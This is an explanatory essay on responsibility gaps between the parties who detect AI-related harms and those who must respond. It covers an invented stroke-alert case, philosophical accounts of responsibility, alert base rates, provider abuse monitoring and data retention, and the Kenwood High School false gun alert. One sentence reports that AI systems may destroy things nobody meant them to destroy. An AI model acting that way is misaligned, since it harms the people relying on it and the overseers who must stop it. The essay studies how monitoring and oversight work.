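# Responsibility gaps when one party detects an AI-related harm and another must respond

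## The parties and the idea of a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it, or when everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. Philosophers first used the term for machines that learn, but it also fits a more ordinary problem with AI systems and the monitoring tools around them. Companies use software to scan chats, camera feeds and patient records for signs of danger, such as threats, weapons or symptoms of illness. Whoever notices the sign often cannot deal with the danger, so someone in a different organisation has to check the sign, block something, warn someone or call for help.

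*Detection* is noticing the sign, whether by software, human reviewers, or both. The *response* is what anyone then does about the danger, including deciding to do nothing. An *alert* is the message that connects the two. Even when detection works perfectly, the harm can still happen, because the people on either side of the alert work for different companies and each company can show that it did its own job.

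### The parties

In an invented case, a home-care agency gives its elderly clients tablets with a chat assistant. At 11:10 on a Friday night, one client, Mrs Hale, types that her left arm has gone numb and she keeps losing her words. Monitoring software marks the message as a possible stroke and emails an alert to the agency's office, where nobody reads the inbox at night. A carer finds her at eight the next morning, alive but with damage that earlier treatment might have limited.

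The *model provider* developed the assistant's language model and sells access to it. The *integrator* built that model into the tablet app and installed the app for the agency. The *safety vendor* sold the monitoring software. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The ambulance service is an *outside responder*. Like the police, it can go to someone's door, but it doesn't know about an emergency until somebody calls. Mrs Hale is the *affected person*. She is also the user, but an affected person may never have used the system, for example when someone else types a threat against them into a chatbot.

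One company can hold several of these positions, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes in its map of AI supply chains. For example, a model provider that runs its own public chatbot and monitoring is provider, integrator and safety vendor at once. When different companies hold the positions, knowledge is divided among them. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable, since developers know things about the model that nobody else does and deployers control the setting in which it does good or harm.

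### Four ways to divide detection from response

In Mrs Hale's case, the safety vendor detects the problem and the agency, as the deployer, decides how to respond. The vendor has the message and the time it arrived, while the agency has her address, her medical file and a key to her door. A school or hospital that buys a monitoring tool is in much the same position as the agency.

If she had typed the same words into a public chatbot run by the model provider, the provider would detect the harm, but only outsiders could intervene. The provider could show her an emergency number or have a reviewer read the conversation, but it would have no carer to send and might not know where she lives.

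Misuse divides responsibility differently. Suppose someone with a login to the app uses it to write scam letters to other clients. The model provider may notice the pattern, but the traffic reaches it under the integrator's account, and the integrator controls the user's access. The integrator can close that one login, whereas the provider's main option is to cut off the integrator, along with every client who did nothing wrong. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a downstream company, such as the integrator, removes a model's safety guardrails, liability should move away from the developer and towards the deployer or user.

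The deployer may also need to alert the model provider. The agency's nurses notice that, since an update, the assistant has been giving clients wrong advice about missed pills. The agency, as the deployer, can take the tablet computers away, but only the model provider can repair the model. Hopkins and colleagues describe how an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing of the change or being able to reverse it. The deployer then blames the update, and the provider blames the way the integrator built the model into the product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, supports the deployer on one point, stating that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

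In each of these arrangements, the party that knows about the harm lacks the power to act on it, and poor visibility along the supply chain makes this problem worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation".

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about who was responsible for Mrs Hale may be using "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these senses in a 1967 essay with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and analyses in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he blamed the winter storms. The doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts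 held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. It assumes sanity and works out what each of the remaining senses of responsibility requires.

| Sense | What it requires | In Mrs Hale's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Being one of the causes, though not necessarily the main one | The stroke; arguably also the unread inbox |
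| Holding the role | A task or duty that comes with one's position | Nobody had the job of reading alerts at night |
| Deserving blame | Being a cause, with control and foresight, and falling short of a standard of care | Depends on who knew that nobody read the inbox |
| Owing compensation | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm of the kind the duty covers | Possibly the agency |

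A gap can exist in one row and not in another. Here the causal account is complete, and the gap is in the role. Such a gap is easy to leave open. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites an interview study in which engineers accepted responsibility only for the components under their direct control, which would not include an inbox at a customer's office.

In other cases, someone holds the role on paper but deserves little blame. Suppose the agency had named a night supervisor who was also driving between clients and had forty other alerts to read. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The supervisor's role fails the last two conditions, so her name on the rota is weak evidence that she is to blame.

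Blame also does not always determine who owes compensation. An employer can owe money for an employee's carelessness, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the employer can be responsible in this way without having causally contributed to the harm. So Mrs Hale might get compensation from an agency whose directors did nothing wrong. She might also get nothing, even though several people behaved badly, if none of them owed her a legal duty.

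### Learning machines, many hands and crumple zones

Matthias (2004) named the debate in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that lists what it will do in normal use, and this transfers control from the maker to the operator. A man who burns his house down with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't understand exploding to be something candles do.

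This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did not command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, though it may be able to prove that waiting times will shrink overall. In such cases, Matthias writes, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and society must either give up the machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

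Another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, is close to an alert system. Its designers have tuned it to miss almost nothing, which means it raises more false alarms. Matthias argues that a human expert could not check each result and take responsibility for it, because the program exists for places that have no expert. That reasoning does not apply to Mrs Hale's case, because the purpose of an alert is to bring in a person. His argument may still apply to a message that the software fails to flag for reasons that are hard to trace in its training, but it is of little relevance to an alert that arrived in an inbox on time.

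The other, older root of the idea concerns public officials, not machines. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each person by whether they contributed to the outcome and did so voluntarily. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) takes up the same problem in complex organisations.

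This fits the home-care case much better. A manager cut the night shift. The vendor's installer entered the office email address because it was on the form. The integrator's product lead never asked who would read the emails. Each of them contributed, nobody forced them, and each can truthfully say that she did not know what the other two had done. Ignorance is an excuse, within limits, and when a task is split across companies, people often don't know what the others are doing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that bureaucracies and corporations had this gap in blame before learning machines, and that AI adds new versions of it, along with opacity. They also describe a gap that opens before any harm, when the people who design or use a system, such as the installer, are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it.

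When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, someone may still be blamed. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators, facing many alarms at once, inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. Later reports revealed that the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the chain of events.

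Her more recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, and the safety driver had been looking down. Porter and colleagues, writing after the criminal case ended, accept that the driver was negligent but point out that she alone was held criminally liable, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

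In Elish's account, the idea shows who absorbs a gap in accountability but does not explain why the gap arose, and not every failure produces a crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer. The technician had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already found the software fault after months of inquiry. Whoever receives an alert loses the protection of not knowing. Once the email exists, the person with the inbox password appears to have known about the problem, whether or not she had the time, information or authority to act.

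### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers reject the idea of a responsibility gap. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers on the subject into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but are not very worried, and those who are worried. Tigard (2020), a doubter, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that pessimists who want to drastically scale back or halt AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap both wrongly assume that technology has created one.

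Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues in detail for a similar conclusion and goes further, claiming that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts with a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer. Kiener's rule is that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she took every proper precaution. On his view, many people meet both conditions when AI is involved, and each is fully responsible, however many others are too.

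The causation half of the rule is hard to apply to an unanswered alert. The lorry driver hit the child, whereas people at the agency failed to stop Mrs Hale's stroke getting worse. Kiener discusses two theories of causation that lead to different conclusions here. One defines causing as transferring energy, which an unread email does not do. On the other, causing means making a difference, and reading the email would probably have made one. Anyone who wants to hold people responsible for ignoring alerts needs something like the second theory.

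Even that theory has a weakness, which tends to show up in divided systems. Suppose the vendor's installer had also mistyped the address. The vendor could correctly say that the right address would have changed nothing because nobody was reading, and the agency could correctly say that reading would have changed nothing because nothing arrived. Kiener holds that when two causes are each enough to produce a harm, both parties are fully responsible, since another party's guilt is no excuse. But he also excuses a mere backup whose failure never had any effect, and the agency would surely claim to be the backup. Porter and colleagues use a broader test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. Under that test, both failures arguably count as causes.

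When every actor is human and known, the dispute probably matters little for blame. Under Matthias's control condition, the people who chose the address and cut the night shift are responsible for the unread alert. Only a message that the software missed could leave a responsibility gap in his sense. Matthias thinks traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge such a gap, and he calls for moral practice and legislation to address it but does not say how. An investigator following Thompson's method would interview the manager, the installer and the product lead separately to find out what each knew. Elish's cases are a reason to do those interviews before blaming the carer who arrived at eight.

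The "no gap" view seems right that some people here ought to answer to Mrs Hale. It is less helpful in settling whose job it was to respond. All three companies can be fully answerable on Saturday morning even though each assumed on Friday night that one of the others would ring for an ambulance. Kiener concedes that an abundance of responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. If he and Tigard are right, the remedy is for the companies to agree in advance who reads the alerts and who calls for help, which requires no new theory of responsibility.

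## How an alert is produced and who can see what

An alert can pass through nine steps: input, score, threshold, human review, routing, acknowledgement, decision, action and record. Mrs Hale's alert went from the software to the agency's office without human review, and it stopped there because nobody acknowledged it. Several companies usually control these steps, and each sees only part of what happens.

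### From message to response

The *input* is the data the software examines. The integrator usually controls it because the integrator's app sends the data, which may be a single message, the whole conversation, or the conversation plus a code for the user. This choice can affect whether the software recognises an emergency. Mrs Hale's numb arm might only mean that she slept on it, but it is an emergency if she also keeps losing her words.

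A *classifier*, a program that sorts text or images into categories, then gives the input a *score* for each kind of harm it covers. The safety vendor or model provider controls this step, including the list of harms. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. That list doesn't include strokes, so an agency that relied on this filter alone would get no alert about one, however well the filter worked.

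The *threshold* is the score at which the software raises an alert. Vendors usually set a default and let the customer change it, as Microsoft does with the severity levels of its filters.

Someone may then *review* the alert before it goes further. The reviewers can work for the vendor, the model provider or the deployer, and AI models now do some of the reviewing. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring, software first scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate. A language model may then check a sample of what the software flagged. If the result is too uncertain, a Microsoft employee may also review the content. Once Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

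*Routing* determines who receives the alert. The vendor's software sends it, but the deployer normally supplies the address, which is why Mrs Hale's alert went only to an office inbox. Cancellations need routing too. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police handcuffed a student after reviewers had cancelled the alert.

An *acknowledgement* is a person's confirmation that they have seen the alert. It has to come from the deployer's staff, though the vendor can design software that keeps ringing until they respond. A delivery receipt from a mail server doesn't count, because it shows only that the message arrived.

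The *decision* and the *action* belong mostly to the deployer, which can telephone Mrs Hale, send someone with a key or call an ambulance. Software can also act automatically, but somebody still has to check that the action worked. OpenAI, for example, alerts its business customers when an AI system may be destroying something that nobody meant it to destroy. In each alert, OpenAI states whether it registered a block on the request, but it warns that a registered block does not confirm that the system stopped.

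Finally, each party keeps its own *record*. The vendor's log shows that the email left at 11:11, and the agency's mail server shows that it arrived, but neither shows whether anyone was on duty to read it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so a family that starts asking questions in the sixth week may find that the provider's copy has been deleted.

### Why most alerts are false

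Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a real threat. The classifier catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are real. In general:

$$\text{share of alerts that are real}=\frac{p\,c}{p\,c+(1-p)\,f}$$

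The *base rate* $p$ is the share of conversations that contain a real threat. The classifier catches a share $c$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless conversations. With $p=0.00001$, $c=0.9$ and $f=0.001$, about 0.9% of flagged conversations contain a real threat.

Most of the alerts are false mainly because real threats are so rare. If the same classifier ran somewhere with a hundred times as many real threats, 900 of its roughly 1,900 alerts, or 47%, would be real. Even if a vendor truthfully advertises that its product wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, a school or agency still won't know what share of its alerts are real.

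Human review makes the alerts much more reliable. Reviewers who discard 95% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones leave about 50 false alerts and 8 true ones, so 14% of the alerts that reach the deployer are real. But they have also discarded about one real threat, in addition to the one the classifier missed. Their employer may have to explain that decision to a victim's family, a risk that a vendor avoids by forwarding every alert.

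If 100 agencies share the 1,009 unreviewed alerts equally, each gets about ten, and at least 91 never see a real one. Staff at those agencies learn from experience that the alerts are wrong, which makes it harder to blame any one of them for ignoring the next alert.

The threshold affects who does the work and who takes the blame. The table below uses invented figures for the same million conversations and assumes each alert takes three minutes to check.

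| Threshold | Real threats flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 100 | 6% | 5 hours |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 50 hours |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more real threat and adds 450 hours of checking. If the deployer does the checking, the vendor takes on none of that work and can answer any complaint by saying that it sent the alert. The high threshold gives the deployer little to read, but four real threats raise no alert, and people will blame the vendor for those. So a vendor has reason to set the threshold low whenever somebody else has to read the results.

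A model provider that acts on its own alerts has a reason to be more cautious, because each false alarm may drive away a paying customer. If a customer's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It cuts the customer off only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A week's grace is understandable when the customer may be a company with thousands of innocent users, but an alert about a stroke would be useless after a week.

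### Products built on someone else's model

Mrs Hale's app sends each message to the model provider through an *API*, an interface that lets one company's software call another's, and then shows her the reply. Either company can look for signs of danger along the way.

The provider's monitoring mainly looks for people who break its rules. Microsoft's system, for example, looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct. One frightened message on a Friday night isn't a recurring pattern and breaks no rule. The usual response to a breach is to ban the account. *System Trust and Reporting*, from Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. A ban can stop a scammer, but it would only have cut off Mrs Hale's access to the service.

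Providers also offer detection tools for integrators to use themselves. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free moderation tool, and an integrator can request moderation scores along with the model's replies. OpenAI computes the scores, but the integrator must read them and decide which ones are high enough to matter and what to do about them.

The provider normally doesn't know who is typing. OpenAI therefore recommends that integrators send a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each user. The integrator makes the code by *hashing* an email address or username, which converts it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then tell that one person sent forty suspicious requests, but only the integrator can match the code to an account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement with a gateway company in the middle that passes requests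 and codes on to several providers.

These codes are optional. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily suspend only the user whose code came with the requests. Without a code, it may suspend the integrator's whole organisation. OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and it relies on the integrator to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

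Other companies have similar tools. Microsoft can show an integrator a list of potentially abusive users, though the list depends on the user information the integrator sent. Anthropic lets integrators register a profile for each end customer and attach it to requests.

When a cloud company stands between the provider and the integrator, the provider may never learn what people did with its model, even though it knows the model best. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own computers, does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, and has its own employees review flagged content. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar mode. Some model providers require human review as a condition of access to their models, but AWS does the reviewing and doesn't share the content with them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still makes the customer responsible for whatever its end users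 type.

### When the provider keeps no data

Many hospitals, banks and law firms cannot let another company store their text. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the provider does not keep prompts or replies after answering a request. OpenAI's terms make customers with these agreements responsible for their users' conduct and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. OpenAI also leaves the reason blank in the alerts it sends them. Microsoft offers a comparable arrangement without human review and warns that detection may be less accurate as a result.

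These agreements have exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Regardless of the customer's settings, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that its staff can review and report them.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether zero retention was still safe for their most capable models. Anthropic began requiring customers to accept 30 days of data storage, starting with its Claude Fable 5 model, because an attacker can spread an attack over many requests that look harmless one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. OpenAI was also concerned about attacks spread over many requests, and gave the example of a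 user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

OpenAI's solution, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), was Private Safety Processing. Automated software compares related conversations in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar compromise. Anthropic runs the detection, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, and alerts about serious misuse go directly to the customer's reviewers.

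Both systems protect privacy by handing more of the response to the customer. This makes sense for the large banks that helped design Anthropic's version, since their security teams have the training and legal clearance to read the material. Smaller customers may have no such team. Another problem arises when the customer is an integrator, because the alerts go to the integrator's staff, and the deployer learns of them only if the integrator passes them on.

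A deployer can avoid outside monitoring by running a model on its own computers. Hopkins and colleagues mention EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as developers that release complete models for public use. If the agency ran one of these models itself, the developer would see no messages and could not suspend anyone. The agency would hold all the information, but it would get no alerts unless it bought or built a detector.

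### Who holds what

The table below assumes that an integrator has built its product on a provider's API and that the deployer has bought monitoring separately.

| Party | Content of the message | User's identity | Context | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Held for a limited time; little or nothing under zero retention | Usually a code at most | Patterns across its customers | Refuse a reply, block a code, cut off the integrator |
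| Cloud host, if any | Flagged content, unless the customer has opted out of review | The customer's account | The customer's pattern of use | Suspend the customer |
| Integrator | Whatever its app stores | Account details | How the product works | Change the app, close an account |
| Safety vendor | Whatever it scans | Whatever the deployer supplies | Similar alerts elsewhere | Alert the deployer |
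| Deployer | Whatever the app or alert shows | Name and address | Files, history, staff who know the person | Telephone, visit, call for help |
| Outside responder | What the caller passes on | What the caller passes on | Little at first | Enter, treat, arrest |

If only the model provider had noticed Mrs Hale's message, it would have had to send her code to the integrator. The integrator would have matched the code to a tablet and told the agency, which would have looked up her address and called an ambulance. Each handover would have required someone to be available to receive it.

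### Research on AI supply chains

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this limited view the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model before a user types anything. Several companies can each add instructions to the same model, and each can see only what it added. If the integrator had told the assistant never to discuss symptoms, the agency might not know why the assistant changed the subject when Mrs Hale mentioned her arm.

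*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies withhold what they know about risks mostly to protect commercial confidentiality. Contracts could fix that. The paper also describes problems that disclosure would not solve. A company may not know it has created a risk, and some risks come from combining two companies' products and appear only once someone uses the combination.

Hiring software is a well-documented example of such combinations. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, searched three research databases for studies of AI hiring tools and analysed how the EU, New York City and Colorado regulate them. They argue that a program that reads CVs may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off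 score. New York City's law places every duty on the employer, while vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit. A study the paper cites found that only 5% of employers posted the audit reports the law required.

Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated fully. That goes further than their evidence, because they reviewed other people's findings and did not test a supply chain whose members cooperated. Companies that did cooperate could pool what they know. The low rate of reporting in New York also has a simpler possible explanation, that many employers ignored the law or decided it didn't apply to them.

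In their study of remedies, Hopkins and colleagues used existing datasets and information about companies' products to sort the participants in AI supply chains into six roles, then worked through a health-care example in three simplified kinds of market. They distinguish halting a harm from correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. This distinction is useful for alerts because the party best able to pay compensation is often not the one that could have halted the harm.

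Fewer researchers have interviewed the people who build these systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites a 2023 study by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who spoke to 27 AI engineers. Engineers in those interviews accepted responsibility only for their own components, but the sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* works on a much larger scale. Its researchers started with 36 model providers and ran automated Google searches for each month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations, many of which both supply other organisations and depend on them. A regulator could use it to find out whose models a given company relies on. But the data leave out private deals and are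 most complete around the large model providers, so a home-care agency's contract with its monitoring vendor would probably be missing. Even a complete map would show only that the vendor supplies the agency, and someone would still have to ask the agency to find out that nobody reads the inbox at night.

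## Passing on an alert and its cancellation at Kenwood High School

In the invented case of Mrs Hale, nobody read the alert until it was too late. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, fifteen people received an alert, and the staff responsible for checking it were right to cancel it, which they did within about two minutes. The school's principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert, and police drew their guns on a group of students and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps.

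The alert came from Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how it works. Software scans footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms and estimates how likely a threat is. Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections that pass a set threshold and forward some of them to the school district with video and an enlarged image. Omnilert therefore both supplies the safety software and employs the first human reviewers.

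Trained staff in the district's safety office then either *validate* an alert, which means they notify the police, or *cancel* it, which means nobody does anything further. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman.

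### The evening of 20 October

Taki Allen and three friends were outside the school after football practice, waiting for a ride home and eating Doritos that their coach had given them. The district's timeline of what followed covers nineteen minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
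| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students later sued, and their complaint gives slightly different times from the district's. According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026), the complaint says that the alert went out at about 7:05 and that six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21, two minutes before the first officer arrived in the district's account. In both accounts, the principal made her report more than ten minutes after the cancellation. The students also allege that she sent the resource officer a text message and a screenshot of Allen holding the bag, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot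 to the police department.

In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) retells the complaint's account of the stop. Eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Allen told television reporters that he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to their story in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026).

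In a statement soon afterwards, the principal referred to "the individual that was searched" and to other students who witnessed the incident, which suggests that police searched only Allen. The complaint is probably more accurate, since WCBM's report describes body-camera footage of officers approaching the students with guns drawn and then handcuffing them. The students also allege that the principal texted colleagues that evening that it had been a bag of chips, adding four crying-with-laughter emojis.

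### The inspector general's report

Several people complained to Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education that the system didn't work and that it targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office investigated and sent its findings to the district's superintendent in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner covered the findings in detail.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it as a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video, and paused it to zoom in on the student's hand. Investigators found that zooming in could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who said that officers had already cleared the school grounds. She noticed only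 afterwards that someone had cancelled the alert.

The students dispute this account and allege that she took no steps to find out whether the alert was still active. If she did try to reach the safety office before contacting the resource officer, and nobody answered, that office is partly responsible for the failure. The district's timeline doesn't settle the question because it mentions neither an attempted call nor when she first opened the alert.

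The district told investigators that principals, assistant principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts, and nobody had received individual training. Without the logs, it is harder to tell whether the principal knew that alerts were for awareness only, and so harder to assign blame. If she knew, she broke the rule when she called a police officer, but if nobody had told her, she did roughly what most people would do on seeing what looks like a gun at their school.

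According to the report, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. So for every 10,000 flagged objects, Omnilert forwarded about 400 alerts, and fewer than four of those required notifying the police. The students' complaint describes this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews objects that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not wrong 99% of the time. Still, anyone who received a forwarded alert should have expected it not to require the police.

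Principals had little chance to learn this from experience. The Banner says only that there were thousands of alerts. If there were 4,000 over those two years, the central safety office would have seen five or six a day, while an average school among the district's 165 would have seen about one a month. Unlike the reviewers, the principal probably wasn't used to false alarms.

The accounts also differ on what the software reacted to. Omnilert's spokesperson said that the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems in the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general wrote that the system had not detected "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. According to Matthews's summary of the report, the object's reflective surface also contributed. These explanations could all be true of an image in which a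 shiny object sticks out slightly from a hand held near the hip. Allen's account is harder to reconcile with them, because he told Griffin (2025) that he had finished his crisps and put the bag in his pocket minutes before the police arrived. But the alert was already almost twenty minutes old by then, so he may have been describing a later moment.

There is also a smaller discrepancy in the number of cameras. The district has said that the system uses over 7,000, and *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (Campus Security Today, 2023) gives the same figure, but the inspector general counted 9,500. The district may have added cameras since the launch and kept using the old number.

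The inspector general concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it concentrates on moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it is less accurate at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in the evening. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates across groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, remains sceptical about the technology's use on Black people. He also questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no test of the software could answer.

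The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train on the procedures twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and its police partners that November. It also said the report affirmed its own internal review.

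### Five handovers

Information about Allen's bag was passed on five times before officers reached him. The table shows what was lost each time, and the last column gives one change that would probably have kept armed police away.

| Handover | What the sender knew | What the receiver saw | One change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers to the fifteen recipients | The software had flagged a likely gun, with 90% probability according to the complaint | Video and an enlarged image | Reviewers discard the image |
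| Safety staff to the other recipients | There was no gun | A cancellation message, easy to miss while looking at the enlarged image | The app prints "cancelled" across the image itself |
| Principal to resource officer | The image, but not the cancellation | A text message and, allegedly, a screenshot | The principal reaches the safety office first |
| Resource officer to precinct | What the principal had sent | A call and, allegedly, the same screenshot | The officer asks the police facilitator who had helped cancel the alert |
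| Precinct to patrol officers | What the resource officer had reported | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | A dispatcher checks the alert's status before sending anyone |

One recipient acting on an alert is enough to bring the police, but every recipient has to notice the cancellation to stop them. Three of the fifteen people who received the Kenwood alert cancelled it. Suppose each of the other twelve had a one-in-twenty chance of overlooking the cancellation. The chance that at least one would overlook it is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. With three other recipients instead of twelve, it falls to 14%. Most of these lapses do no harm, since a person who overlooks the cancellation has usually overlooked the alert as well. But over thousands of alerts, somebody will eventually read the alert and miss the cancellation.

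This supports the inspector general's advice to review the number of recipients, although a shorter list might leave out someone who needs the alert. If a student has a gun, the principal would want to know at once, because she is one of the few people who can lock the doors. The district could send principals only validated alerts, but at Kenwood that would have delayed the alert by up to two minutes, which is a long time in a shooting. Printing the cancellation across the image would avoid this delay, and it would have helped even if the principal had never looked at another message.

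That safeguard doesn't work for a screenshot taken before the cancellation arrives. The live alert in Omnilert's system changed at 7:06, but a picture saved a minute earlier would still have shown an apparent gun each time someone forwarded it. Anyone who receives such a picture has to check the system or call the safety office to find out whether it is current.

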